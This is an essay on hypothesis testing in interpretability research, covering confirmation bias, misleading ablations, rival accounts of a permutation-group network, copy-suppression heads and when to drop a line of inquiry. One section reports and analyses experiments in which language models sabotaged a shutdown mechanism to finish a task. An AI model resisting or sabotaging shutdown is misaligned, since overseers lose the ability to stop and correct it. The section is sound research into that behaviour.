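Even with rivals in mind, people tend to check cases where they expect their hypothesis to hold. The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted. A typical student guessed "numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, learned that it fitted, and grew more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it without first announcing a wrong rule.

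People often cite this as proof that one should look for a "no" answer. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They call a test of a case that should fit the hypothesis a positive test, which can still come back negative. Whether it can expose an error depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Wason's task is an awkward case because every triple that fits the usual guess also fits the true rule, so a positive test can't show that the guess is wrong. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two", the triple 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the student's guess.

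When the property is rare, positive tests are often much better. Suppose that out of 10,000 passages, 100 mention a river, 100 activate a certain neuron, and 60 do both. The hypothesis that the neuron is active exactly when a passage mentions a river is then wrong. Testing a random river passage has a 40% chance of revealing the error, while testing a random passage without a river has only about a 0.4% chance (40 in 9,900).

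Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron responds to rivers, but it actually responds to any body of water. Every river passage will fit the researcher's hypothesis, as in Wason's task, and random passages without rivers will mostly have nothing to do with water, so they won't reveal the error either. The quickest way to find it is to try a passage about a lake, but to think of that test, the researcher first needs "bodies of water" as a rival hypothesis. So when choosing a passage that the current hypothesis predicts won't activate the neuron, it is usually best to pick one that a rival hypothesis predicts will.

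### Models that sabotaged their own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism when told, partway through a set of maths problems, that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. An obvious and alarming hypothesis was that the models had a drive to preserve themselves.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a more mundane explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their work in a similar environment, where the model repeatedly runs a command to get its next problem and has to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, a message warns that the next call will shut the machine down. A model that obeys therefore never gets to submit its answers, and the original instructions didn't make clear which goal mattered more.

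The researchers counted a model as complying only if it made that next call immediately. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. The non-compliant runs therefore include harmless ones in which the model looked around or tried to save its work. The researchers ran Gemini 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
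| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Same, but shutdown also means wiping the model and installing a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The idea for the third condition came from reading Gemini's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

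These results are much more likely if the models were confused about priorities than if they had a strong survival drive, which should have shown up when the shutdown meant replacement. They are only weak evidence against a mild drive that gives way to clear instructions, since that would also produce a score of 100%. Google DeepMind accepts this and concludes that the environment is too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence about self-preservation either way. Even with a perfect score in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could also be up to about 0.3%.

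The last condition is the most convincing because it removes the conflict without telling the model how to rank its goals. The step from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because the clearer prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, which may account for some of the improvement. The prompt included this instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped calling any command, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown.

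A third explanation is that Gemini may have treated the shutdown warning as a puzzle. In its reasoning, it wondered whether the message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original prompt and 89% of those with the advance instruction. When a commenter objected that the advance instruction wasn't very ambiguous, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and players assume they have to find a way around it. This is different from being unsure which instruction comes first, but the experiments don't distinguish the two explanations because a blunt statement of priorities would probably fix both problems.

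Palisade's follow-up found that clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its environment, they worked less well than its own prompts, which fits the view that small changes in wording matter a lot.

Commenters mainly disagreed about what the rival hypothesis was. One critic argued that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the job afterwards, and that this had been the worry all along. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning in current models without removing it. One of the researchers answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment provides no additional evidence of the general tendency. The critic did not think the distinction mattered much. By this point the two sides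 agreed on nearly all the facts about what the models did.

Running the control with the shutdown at the end would have shown this sooner. It takes only a small change to the environment and could have been the first experiment. Writing down a definition of "self-preservation" before testing for it would also have helped, because a drive that exists regardless of the task should make the model resist shutdown in that control, while a drive to finish the task should not.

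A later one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, leaves open whether resistance to shutdown can return when the instructions aren't obviously ambiguous. It suggests testing this by raising the pressure to finish the task or making the shutdown look like a system fault.

### An ablation that left the information in place

In the shutdown case, the danger was accepting an exciting hypothesis too easily. In the IOI work, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had evidence that could have led them to discard a true hypothesis.

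The researchers hypothesized that the early heads that detect a repeated name matter for indirect object identification (IOI). In an early version of the work, they ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with averages over other IOI sentences, and saw little effect. This suggested that the model doesn't need them.

The fault was in the average. In simplified form, suppose that such a head writes

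output = r + n

where r means "some name has occurred twice" and n identifies the name. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so r is the same in all of them. Averaging blurs n, because the names differ, but leaves r intact. The researchers had therefore removed which name was repeated and kept the fact that one was, and that was enough for the later heads to go on doing much of their job. In the final version they averaged over sentences with three different names, where r is absent, and the heads turned out to matter.

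Comparing likelihoods shows how such a mistake gets into the reasoning. Suppose a researcher begins with even odds on whether the heads matter. If they think the ablation removes everything relevant, they might put the likelihood of "little effect" at 0.05 if the heads matter and 0.9 if they don't. Observing little effect then makes the odds 18 to 1 that the heads don't matter. But if the ablation leaves r in place, the first likelihood might be 0.7, which makes the odds only about 1.3 to 1. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the first calculation rests on a wrong assumption about what the ablation removes.

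The researcher could have checked this directly by comparing the replacement values with the head's outputs on sentences without a repeated name. If a simple probe can still detect that a name was repeated, the ablation has not removed that information. Trying a second kind of replacement is even easier, and if two reasonable ablations disagree, at least one of them isn't measuring what the researcher thinks. Self-repair can also make an important head look idle, which is another reason not to drop a hypothesis after one ablation with a small effect. A null result is better evidence if the same method finds an effect where one is known to exist.

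### Three accounts of one small network

The last case is the most worrying. Three teams studied the network, and the second and third each found important things the previous team had missed, even though the network was tiny, the task was pure mathematics, and the researchers could test every possible input.

The network's task is to combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. Carrying out one permutation and then another always has the same result as a single permutation. The network takes the first two as input and has to output that single one, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group, and this one is S5.

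#### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses a standard piece of mathematics. It is possible to assign a matrix M(a) to every permutation a, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. They suggested that the network looks up M(a) and M(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c a score equal to

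the trace of M(a) × M(b) × M(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, everything cancels, the product is the identity matrix, and the trace is as large as it can be.

Four kinds of evidence supported this explanation. The network's scores resembled the predicted traces. Its input and output weights contained little besides the entries of these matrices. The product matrix could be recovered almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the directions that held the main product matrix increased the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 from random guessing.

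This evidence had gaps, though. The predicted traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the main network's scores, but only 39% to 60% in three other networks trained on the same task. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the network multiplying imperfectly. They also worked out how the neurons multiply in only the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. They expected a similar mechanism for the 4×4 matrices that the network mainly relies on.

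One of their plots showed the input permutations in clusters that matched cosets, which in the simplest case are sets such as "all permutations that move object 1 to place 5". The plotting method is partly random and the clusters differed from run to run, so the researchers weren't sure that the match meant anything.

#### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. After studying weights and activations at length, they noticed that one neuron's input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a certain subgroup. S5 has 156 subgroups, so they could check every neuron against all of them, and almost every neuron followed this pattern for at least one subgroup.

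Suppose the network carries out b and then a. The combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when b moves object 1 to some place k and a moves whatever is in place k to place 5. A neuron can detect when this fails by adding a number from b that depends on where b moves object 1 to the negative of the matching number from a. The two cancel only when the combination moves object 1 to place 5. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so whenever the neuron is active, the combination does not move object 1 to place 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases the first one misses, and neurons for all 25 pairs of objects and places are enough to identify the answer.

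Stander and colleagues then asked which account made the earlier evidence more likely, and argued that much of it fitted both. For example, the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the traces, and removing the relevant weights should do damage under either account. They couldn't find evidence for the matrix multiplication itself, except in the +1 and −1 case. The matrix account also didn't predict that neurons would take one value per coset.

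They also changed the network in several ways to test their account. In one test, they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, which turns negative inputs positive instead of setting them to zero, and the loss fell even lower. This makes sense under the coset account, because a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from everything else. They saw no reason for it under the matrix account.

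#### The same results without any cosets

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, asked whether those experiments would have come out differently if the coset account were false. They repeated the experiments on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group formed by this addition has no smaller groups inside it except the trivial one, so a network can't be using cosets as Stander and colleagues described.

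| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on remainders (Wu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value reduced the loss in both cases, so these results were about as likely without cosets as with them. They looked striking but provided little support for the coset account. Different results could have counted against it, and in that sense the network passed a real test, but quite different networks pass it too.

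Wu and colleagues also found that each earlier account described single neurons correctly but left out how they work together. The coset account requires numbers to cancel in a certain way, but many different sets of numbers do this, including some that would make the network perform badly. The matrix account did not explain how the network carries out the multiplication.

Their own account starts from a small set of vectors that the matrices only ever shuffle among themselves. For the main 4×4 matrices, there are five of these, evenly spaced. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors, b and b′, and together these neurons give each possible answer z the score

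−(sum over all pairs of weight × overlap between b and M b′)

where M is the matrix of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the permutation left over after undoing the inputs x and y. The weight is never negative, and it is zero when b and b′ are the same vector. If z is the right answer, nothing is left over and M changes nothing. The overlap is then large only when b and b′ are the same, which is exactly where the weight is zero. A wrong answer moves some b′ onto a different b, so a large overlap gets a positive weight and lowers the score.

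This also explains why the networks learned one of the two sets of 4×4 matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. If only the size of the matrices mattered, the two should be about equally common. But the smallest set of vectors has five members for the common one and ten for the rare one, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the sets of matrices, the number of vectors is a better predictor of how often the networks learn a set than the size of its matrices.

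#### A test that the earlier accounts could not pass

Wu and colleagues checked how complete an explanation was by turning it into a short proof of how accurate the network is. Trying all 14,400 questions would prove this slowly, but a good explanation should allow a faster proof. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, checked it once, and then calculated how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Anything the explanation leaves out makes that difference larger and weakens the guarantee of accuracy.

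They tried this on 100 networks trained on S5. The coset account didn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. Checking a network with their own account took about a third as long as trying every question, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for roughly half. When they looked into these failures, they found that many of the networks departed from their account in specific ways, such as having no neurons for some of the pairs.

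A correct explanation can still yield a weak guarantee if the calculation is too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues say this may be true of their treatment of the coset account. They don't claim to understand the networks for which their own guarantee fails.

In 2023, then, the next account still belonged to the catch-all of unstated explanations. The case also shows why it can be a mistake to ask which of two explanations is right. Both earlier descriptions of the neurons are true, and Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single neuron's input weights, the two together are equivalent to their own description.

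Some of this could have come out sooner. The clusters in the first team's plot suggested a quick calculation of how much a neuron's input varies within each coset, which is essentially the calculation that later convinced Stander and colleagues. Running the second team's interventions on a network that can't use cosets would have shown how little they discriminated. Anyone who tried to build a working network by hand from either explanation would have found the gap in it, because they would have had to choose numbers that the explanation didn't specify. More careful checks of the two properties already on the list would not have helped, because all 100 networks had both, including the ones nobody can yet explain.

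## Noticing surprises and choosing which to pursue

Chughtai and colleagues saw in a plot that the permutations formed clusters matching cosets. This was an anomaly, an observation their current hypotheses had not led them to expect. They reported the match but did not pursue it. Interpretability researchers must decide all the time whether to pursue an anomaly, because an afternoon of plotting can turn up dozens of odd results, most of which lead to no useful finding.

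How surprising a result is depends on what the researcher expected. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite, 0 means unrelated). A similarity of −0.2 would be very unlikely between random vectors, even though it looks small. For two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length used in Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. But real layers don't write in random directions. When the researchers instead assumed that each layer's output was drawn independently from its actual outputs, a typical reversal was only about three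 standard deviations from the expected value.

### Writing the prediction down first

A researcher with no expectation can't be surprised, and one with a vague expectation can adjust it afterwards without noticing. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an event turned out overestimated how predictable it had been. Writing down a prediction before the experiment is a simple defence against this. The prediction should include a direction, and preferably a rough size, such as "removing this head will cut the logit difference by at least half".

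The TransformerLens tutorial on IOI predicts the logit difference before removing head 9.9. The prediction is 0.57, but the logit difference falls only from 3.55 to 2.92, which leaves 2.35 logits to explain. Without the prediction, that fall would look like a normal result for a moderately useful head, and most people would go on to the next plot.

The tutorial also recommends thinking about how a model could do a task before running anything. For IOI, it suggests two ways the model could avoid answering "John". The model could copy both names and then have an MLP layer erase "John", or earlier heads could steer the copying head away from "John". MLP layers should contribute a lot directly to the logits if the first is right, and attention heads should if the second is right. The results matched the second. The tutorial also correctly predicted an early head that attends from the second "John"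 to the first, but it did not predict the two induction heads, which the model may have already had for another purpose and reused, according to the tutorial. Its author knew the answer in advance, so this is a demonstration rather than a real forecast, but the prediction still made it obvious which heads needed explaining.

### Where surprises come from

Most surprises come from a bug, sampling noise, a general fact about the model that the researcher has mistaken for a fact about the prompt, or a real phenomenon in the behaviour under study.

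The tutorial has a small example of the first. Its text gives the logit difference after the removal as 2.99, but the code printed 2.92. The head's direct contribution is 2.99, so the author may have copied the wrong number. Tests with a known answer make some bugs easy to catch. For instance, patching a run with its own activations should change nothing, and the contributions of all the parts should add up to the output. The tutorial checks the final residual stream this way before splitting it up, and gets 3.552 by both methods.

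Noise is a bigger problem than it looks when a project is young and the samples are small. The tutorial uses eight prompts, with logit differences from 1.72 to 5.77. The average therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.5, and a gap of 0.3 between this set and another set of eight would mean very little. (Comparing the same eight prompts before and after a change is much less noisy.)

The standard example of mistaking a general fact about a model for one specific to the task is GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, which the model needs for nearly any text. When the tutorial patches each MLP layer in turn, this one stands out, and it matters at the second "John", where one would expect to find a detector of repeated names. The tutorial's tentative explanation is that later layers read the input words mostly from this layer's output. Patching the layer could have an effect only at the second name,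 because no other word differs between the two prompts. Repeating the ablation on unrelated text shows that the layer's role is not specific to repeated names.

Simple arithmetic supports checking the dull explanations first. If only one explanation can be true and each check settles its own, the average search is shortest when the researcher starts with the highest ratio of probability to time. Suppose the figures are these:

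| Explanation | Chance | Time to check | Chance per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | 40% | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Noise | 25% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| General fact about the model | 20% | 20 minutes | 1% |
| Real phenomenon | 15% | a week | almost 0 |

The three quick checks take 5 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.35 × 20 = 15 minutes on average. A researcher who skipped them would waste 85% of the week-long studies. The percentages are invented, but the week-long study comes last under almost any realistic figures. The order of the quick checks can vary, and in well-tested code the check for noise might come before the check for bugs.

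### Heads that pushed the wrong way

Two anomalies in the IOI work survived checks like these and turned out to be worth years of research.

Wang and colleagues noticed the first while looking for heads that directly affect the answer. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence about three unrelated names. For the name movers, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, as expected. For heads 10.7 and 11.10 it rose considerably, so these heads had been lowering it. By the tutorial's estimate, head 10.7 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. In a plot of absolute effects, the two heads would have seemed to help the model substantially. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

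Wang and colleagues found the second anomaly while checking whether they had missed a name mover. Most kinds of head in their circuit came in several copies, so they removed all three known name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the damaged model and identified the eight heads with the most direct influence. Before the removal, four of these had resembled weaker name movers, two had attended to both names equally and copied both, one had favoured the first "John", and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Their first explanation was dropout, but results from McGrath and colleagues later undermined it.

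The backup heads also led Wang and colleagues to add a test of completeness, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still leave out every backup. The test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the scores, which should stay close if the circuit has everything relevant. The scores stayed close for random removals and for removals of whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for removals that produced large gaps, they found some as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

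### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism that explains most of the first anomaly and part of the second. The paper studies head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where the head's behavior is useful. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

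In IOI the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. This suppression helps on most text but hurts here. It also explains some of the compensation when researchers remove the name movers. There is then less of a prediction to suppress, so the two negative heads subtract less and the score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this experiment to those two heads. Backup heads make up much of the rest. The name movers' output makes these heads attend less to the name, so they attend to it more once that output is gone. It is still unclear exactly what the backup heads respond to in that output.

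To measure how much of head 10.7 they had explained, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything it does except copy suppression, and calculated

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left ÷ change with the head's direct effect removed)

where the change is a standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, averaged over web text. The answer was 76.9%. This covers what the head does when it acts, but McDougall and colleagues don't claim to predict exactly when, or how strongly, it will do so.

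A third oddity had the same explanation. Other researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the token that an induction head would raise. Head 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small both for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for copy suppression in IOI. Repeated random tokens are very different from IOI prompts, so this was good evidence that the head's behaviour had little to do with the task where people first noticed it. Rushing, one of the co-authors, had also arrived at copy suppression independently while studying backup behaviour. When several unrelated anomalies involve the same part of a model, that part is a good candidate for further study.

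Head 10.7's behavior had looked specific to the prompt but was general to the model. A general behavior is a disappointing find if everyone already knows about it, as with the first MLP layer, but nobody had known about this one. When a check on unrelated text shows that an anomaly is general, researchers should therefore change the question they are asking about it, and only sometimes stop investigating.

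### Why such heads exist

McDougall and colleagues left open why training produces these heads. Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging remains plausible, because removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But this change could be a side effect rather than the reason the heads form. Another theory is that early heads learn to copy words crudely and later heads learn to reduce this copying. If so, copying should appear before suppression in training.

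Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that the Pythia models learn to copy the repeated name before they learn to suppress it. A model that hasn't learned IOI should be right about half the time. Early in training, though, the 160-million-parameter Pythia got only 31.7% right, while its predictions on general text kept improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that lowers that name in the finished model gave it less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting that head's final weights into early versions of three models produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement. The evidence for the theory is indirect, since this head lowers the wrong name and head 10.7 lowers the right one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a case that doesn't fit the theory well. In its small models, the suppressing heads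 work in parallel with the copying heads and can't read their output, so they can hardly be correcting specific mistakes.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough copying heads from six Pythia models to reduce direct support for the right name by 0.5 logits. The smallest model (410 million parameters) made up for all of the loss, while the largest (12 billion) was left with 0.38 logits of damage. Suppression in the intact model was about 25% of the logit difference in the smallest and 5% in the largest, so the largest had much less suppression to release. They saw a similar trend in a second model family. An anomaly that deserves close attention in small models may therefore matter less in large ones, at least for this task.

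### How biologists treated unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their meetings. In *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) and later papers, Dunbar reported that more than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists usually first blamed the method, for example a contaminated sample or the wrong temperature. They began to rethink their theories when a result kept recurring after they changed the method, or when they had several related surprises. A scientist who wanted to dismiss an odd result often couldn't do so in a meeting where colleagues questioned the dismissal and offered their own explanations.

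Blaming the method first is the same policy as checking for bugs first, and it is reasonable as long as someone actually checks. Clark Chinn and William Brewer catalogued what people do instead in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), using the history of science and studies of students. Here are their seven responses, as someone might have applied them to head 10.7 while believing that every head in the circuit helps:

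| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore the result | Plot only the helpful heads |
| Reject it | Blame the patching code without testing it |
| Exclude it | Say the theory covers only helpful heads |
| Set it aside for later | Write it down and carry on |
| Reinterpret it | Put the effect down to the replacement values |
| Adjust the theory slightly | Add a class of heads that hedge |
| Change the theory | Explain the head by what it does on all text |

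A 1998 experiment with undergraduates added an eighth response, being unsure whether to believe the data. None of these responses is always wrong. Setting a result aside is often best in the middle of another experiment, provided the researcher keeps a list of such results and reads it. Wang and colleagues made the slight adjustment, called it speculative, and published the anomaly prominently enough for others to take it further.

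Some of these habits transfer to interpretability better than others. Repeating a biology experiment takes days or weeks and can reveal a contaminated sample. Repeating an interpretability experiment takes minutes, but running the same code on the same prompts mostly reproduces the same bug. It is more useful to vary something, such as by using new prompts, a different kind of ablation, or a colleague's separate code. These checks are quick enough that there is rarely a good reason to conclude that the method probably caused a surprise without trying one. But a model has so many parts that nobody could follow up every surprise, even at five minutes each. A researcher working alone also has no meeting in which to defend dismissing one. Dunbar's observations covered only successful laboratories, with no weaker ones for comparison, so they can't establish that the laboratories' habits caused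 their success.

### Following a hunch without believing it

The practical advice seems to encourage both curiosity about surprises and caution in pursuing them. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) tells researchers to look for unexplained anomalies before settling on a hypothesis, but also says that many research insights are false by default. In the talk on pragmatic interpretability, Nanda describes how the team read transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3, found a lot of strange behaviour, and followed their curiosity for a limited time.

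The two pieces of advice conflict only if pursuing a hunch requires believing it. Suppose 10% of a researcher's exciting hunches are true, and a quick test passes 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 hunches, 8 true ones and 18 false ones pass, so the chance that a hunch is true after a pass is

8 ÷ (8 + 18) ≈ 31%

A hunch that passes the test is roughly three times as likely to be true as it was before, but more than two thirds of the hunches that pass are still wrong. If the quick test takes an hour and a proper investigation takes an eight-hour day, investigating all 100 hunches takes 100 days and finds 10 true ones, or 10 days each. Testing all 100 first takes 12.5 days, and investigating the 26 that pass takes another 26 days and finds 8 true ones, or just under 5 days each. A 31% chance therefore easily justifies another day's work, though not telling anyone that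 the hunch is true.

Passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance to 64%, and passing a third would raise it to 88%, but only if the tests can fail for different reasons. The chance also depends on the initial 10%. People get excited about extreme results, which are unusually likely to be bugs or accidents. If only 2% of hunches about such results are true, passing one test raises the chance to only about 8%.

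### Can people learn which surprises matter?

Researchers rarely know how often the anomalies they pursue lead somewhere, but some seem to have a feel for which ones will. In his guides, Nanda counts this as part of "research taste" and says that it is mostly learned. Experienced researchers can still miss clues, as happened with Othello-GPT's attention heads.

The best-known exercises come from Chris Olah's rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Its suggestions include asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 and discussing the disagreements, and watching what happens when someone else tries an idea the researcher has already had. Olah thinks such exercises helped, but disclaims expertise and gives no comparison with people who didn't do them. The advice Olah collected from other researchers is contradictory. Christian Szegedy blames most of his research mistakes on listening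 to respected mentors' criticisms. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and did badly are less likely to be giving advice.

Olah's note is about choosing research problems, where it takes months to find out whether a choice was good. Choosing which anomalies to pursue should be easier to learn, because feedback comes sooner. A researcher who follows up an odd attention pattern may know the same day whether it was a bug. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people can develop reliable intuitions when a field has regular patterns and gives them plenty of feedback. It is less certain whether patterns are regular enough from one model to the next, because copy suppression shrinks considerably between small and large Pythia models.

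Researchers also get feedback only on the anomalies they pursue, so they can ignore the same valuable kind for years while their record looks excellent. One remedy is to write down a probability that each anomaly will lead to a useful finding, and occasionally to spend an hour on a randomly chosen one that they rejected. After about fifty entries, they would have a rough estimate of how often anomalies lead to useful findings, and would know whether the ones they rated highly did so more often than the ones they dismissed.

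## Deciding when to abandon a line of inquiry

Each answer about an anomaly tends to raise another question, so an investigation can go on for as long as the researcher lets it. Interpretability researchers call an investigation a rabbit hole when they keep spending time on it but no longer learn anything relevant to their original question.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model refuses a harmless request, and she notices an attention head that attends to commas. Over three days she learns that the head does this in all kinds of text, that it also does so in French, and that semicolons get about half as much attention weight as commas. These findings are true and new, but none of them bears on the refusal. The first day's result was already a good reason to stop, because it showed that the head's attention to commas had nothing to do with the request.

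Slow work and narrow questions can both be productive. Waiting a week for a training run is worthwhile if the result will decide between two serious hypotheses. Nanda's close look at a single neuron in Othello-GPT suggested how the model represents the whole board. Asking whether the last few hours changed what the researcher believes about the main question, or what they plan to do next, is therefore a more useful way to spot an unproductive line of inquiry than counting the hours spent or judging the size of the question.

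### Why rabbit holes are hard to notice

The researcher studying the comma head spends three days on it without ever deciding to, because she decides on one five-minute plot at a time. Nanda recommends setting aside regular times to decide what to work on, separate from doing the work, because by default nothing prompts a busy person to reconsider.

Switching between methods can also hide a lack of progress. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) that he sometimes spent months trying one approach after another before realising that they were all failing for the same reason. He'd had the data he needed to see this within a couple of weeks.

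A whole team can make this kind of mistake, especially when a metric keeps improving. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into something readable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team says that in the first six months after Anthropic's early success with the method, it learned little about whether this would work. Its researchers found designs that reproduced activations with less error for the same number of active entries. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before the autoencoders became useful, so the researchers couldn't use a lower error to decide whether to continue.

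The team learned more when it tested specific predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built on a few interpretable sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The team later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

### Rules of thumb

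Nanda's advice to people learning interpretability includes some numbers:

| When | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Every hour or two | Stop and ask whether the work is making progress |
| Two hours without learning anything, in a practice project of one to five days | Try another approach; after two or three dead ends, it is fine to choose another problem |
| Five hours without learning anything, in a larger project | Probably try another approach |
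| Two days without learning anything, in a larger project | Seriously consider doing something else |
| The end of each one- to two-week sprint | Leave, unless the project seems truly promising |

Like the rest of Nanda's advice, these rules aren't based on measurements. The numbers also suit only quick experiments. If each experiment takes eight hours to run, the five-hour rule can't apply as written, and it would make more sense to count uninformative results than hours.

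A disappointing result still counts as learning something, so an ablation that rules out one of two hypotheses restarts the time limit. But the researcher studying the comma head could also claim to have learned something every day, so the rules work only if she counts just the findings relevant to the refusal.

The last rule makes stopping the default, so researchers need a reason to continue. Most projects continue unless someone finds a reason to stop, and people who have put two weeks into an idea are not eager to look for one. Nanda suggests spending an hour or two before each such decision on a post-mortem, reviewing what the researchers learned from the sprint and which choices were mistakes.

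Google DeepMind's team gives similar advice for curiosity-driven exploration. Researchers should set a time limit in advance, and the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days, they should step back and ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything interesting. When the time is up, they should look for an objective test of what they think they have learned, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one and still want to continue, they should set another time limit, but only once.

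The team also recommends starting where a discovery would probably be useful whatever it turned out to be. Its examples include the computation behind long written reasoning and cases of deception in deployed models. It excludes GPT-2 small and toy models because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced systems. Exploring from a poor starting point is more likely to waste effort, since even a correct and surprising finding may be useless.

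One project that the team supervised began by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, token by token. The models mostly agreed but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. When the base model was given the "Wait", it could reconsider fairly well, which suggested that it was failing to reconsider at the right moments. The researchers then ran a test they had not had in mind at the start. They let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

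### Putting the likely failure first

Steinhardt's essay gives a more exact argument for failing fast. Many projects consist of steps that must all succeed. For these, Steinhardt recommends starting with the step that yields the most information per unit of time, which in the simplest case is the one with the highest chance of failure per unit of time. Starting with the easy steps feels like progress, but that work is wasted if a hard step proves impossible. Starting with the hardest step isn't always right either, because it may also take the longest.

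Suppose that a project needs a half-day check, which has a 40% chance of ending the project, and a five-day training run, which has a 60% chance of ending it. If the check comes first, the researcher always spends half a day and goes on to the training run 60% of the time:

0.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.5 days on average

If the training run comes first, the researcher always spends five days and goes on to the check 40% of the time:

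5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.2 days on average

The project has the same 24% chance of success whether the check or the training run comes first. The run is more likely to fail (60%, compared with 40% for the check), but it takes five days and the check takes half a day. Dividing the chance of failure by the number of days gives 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for the check and 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12 for the run.

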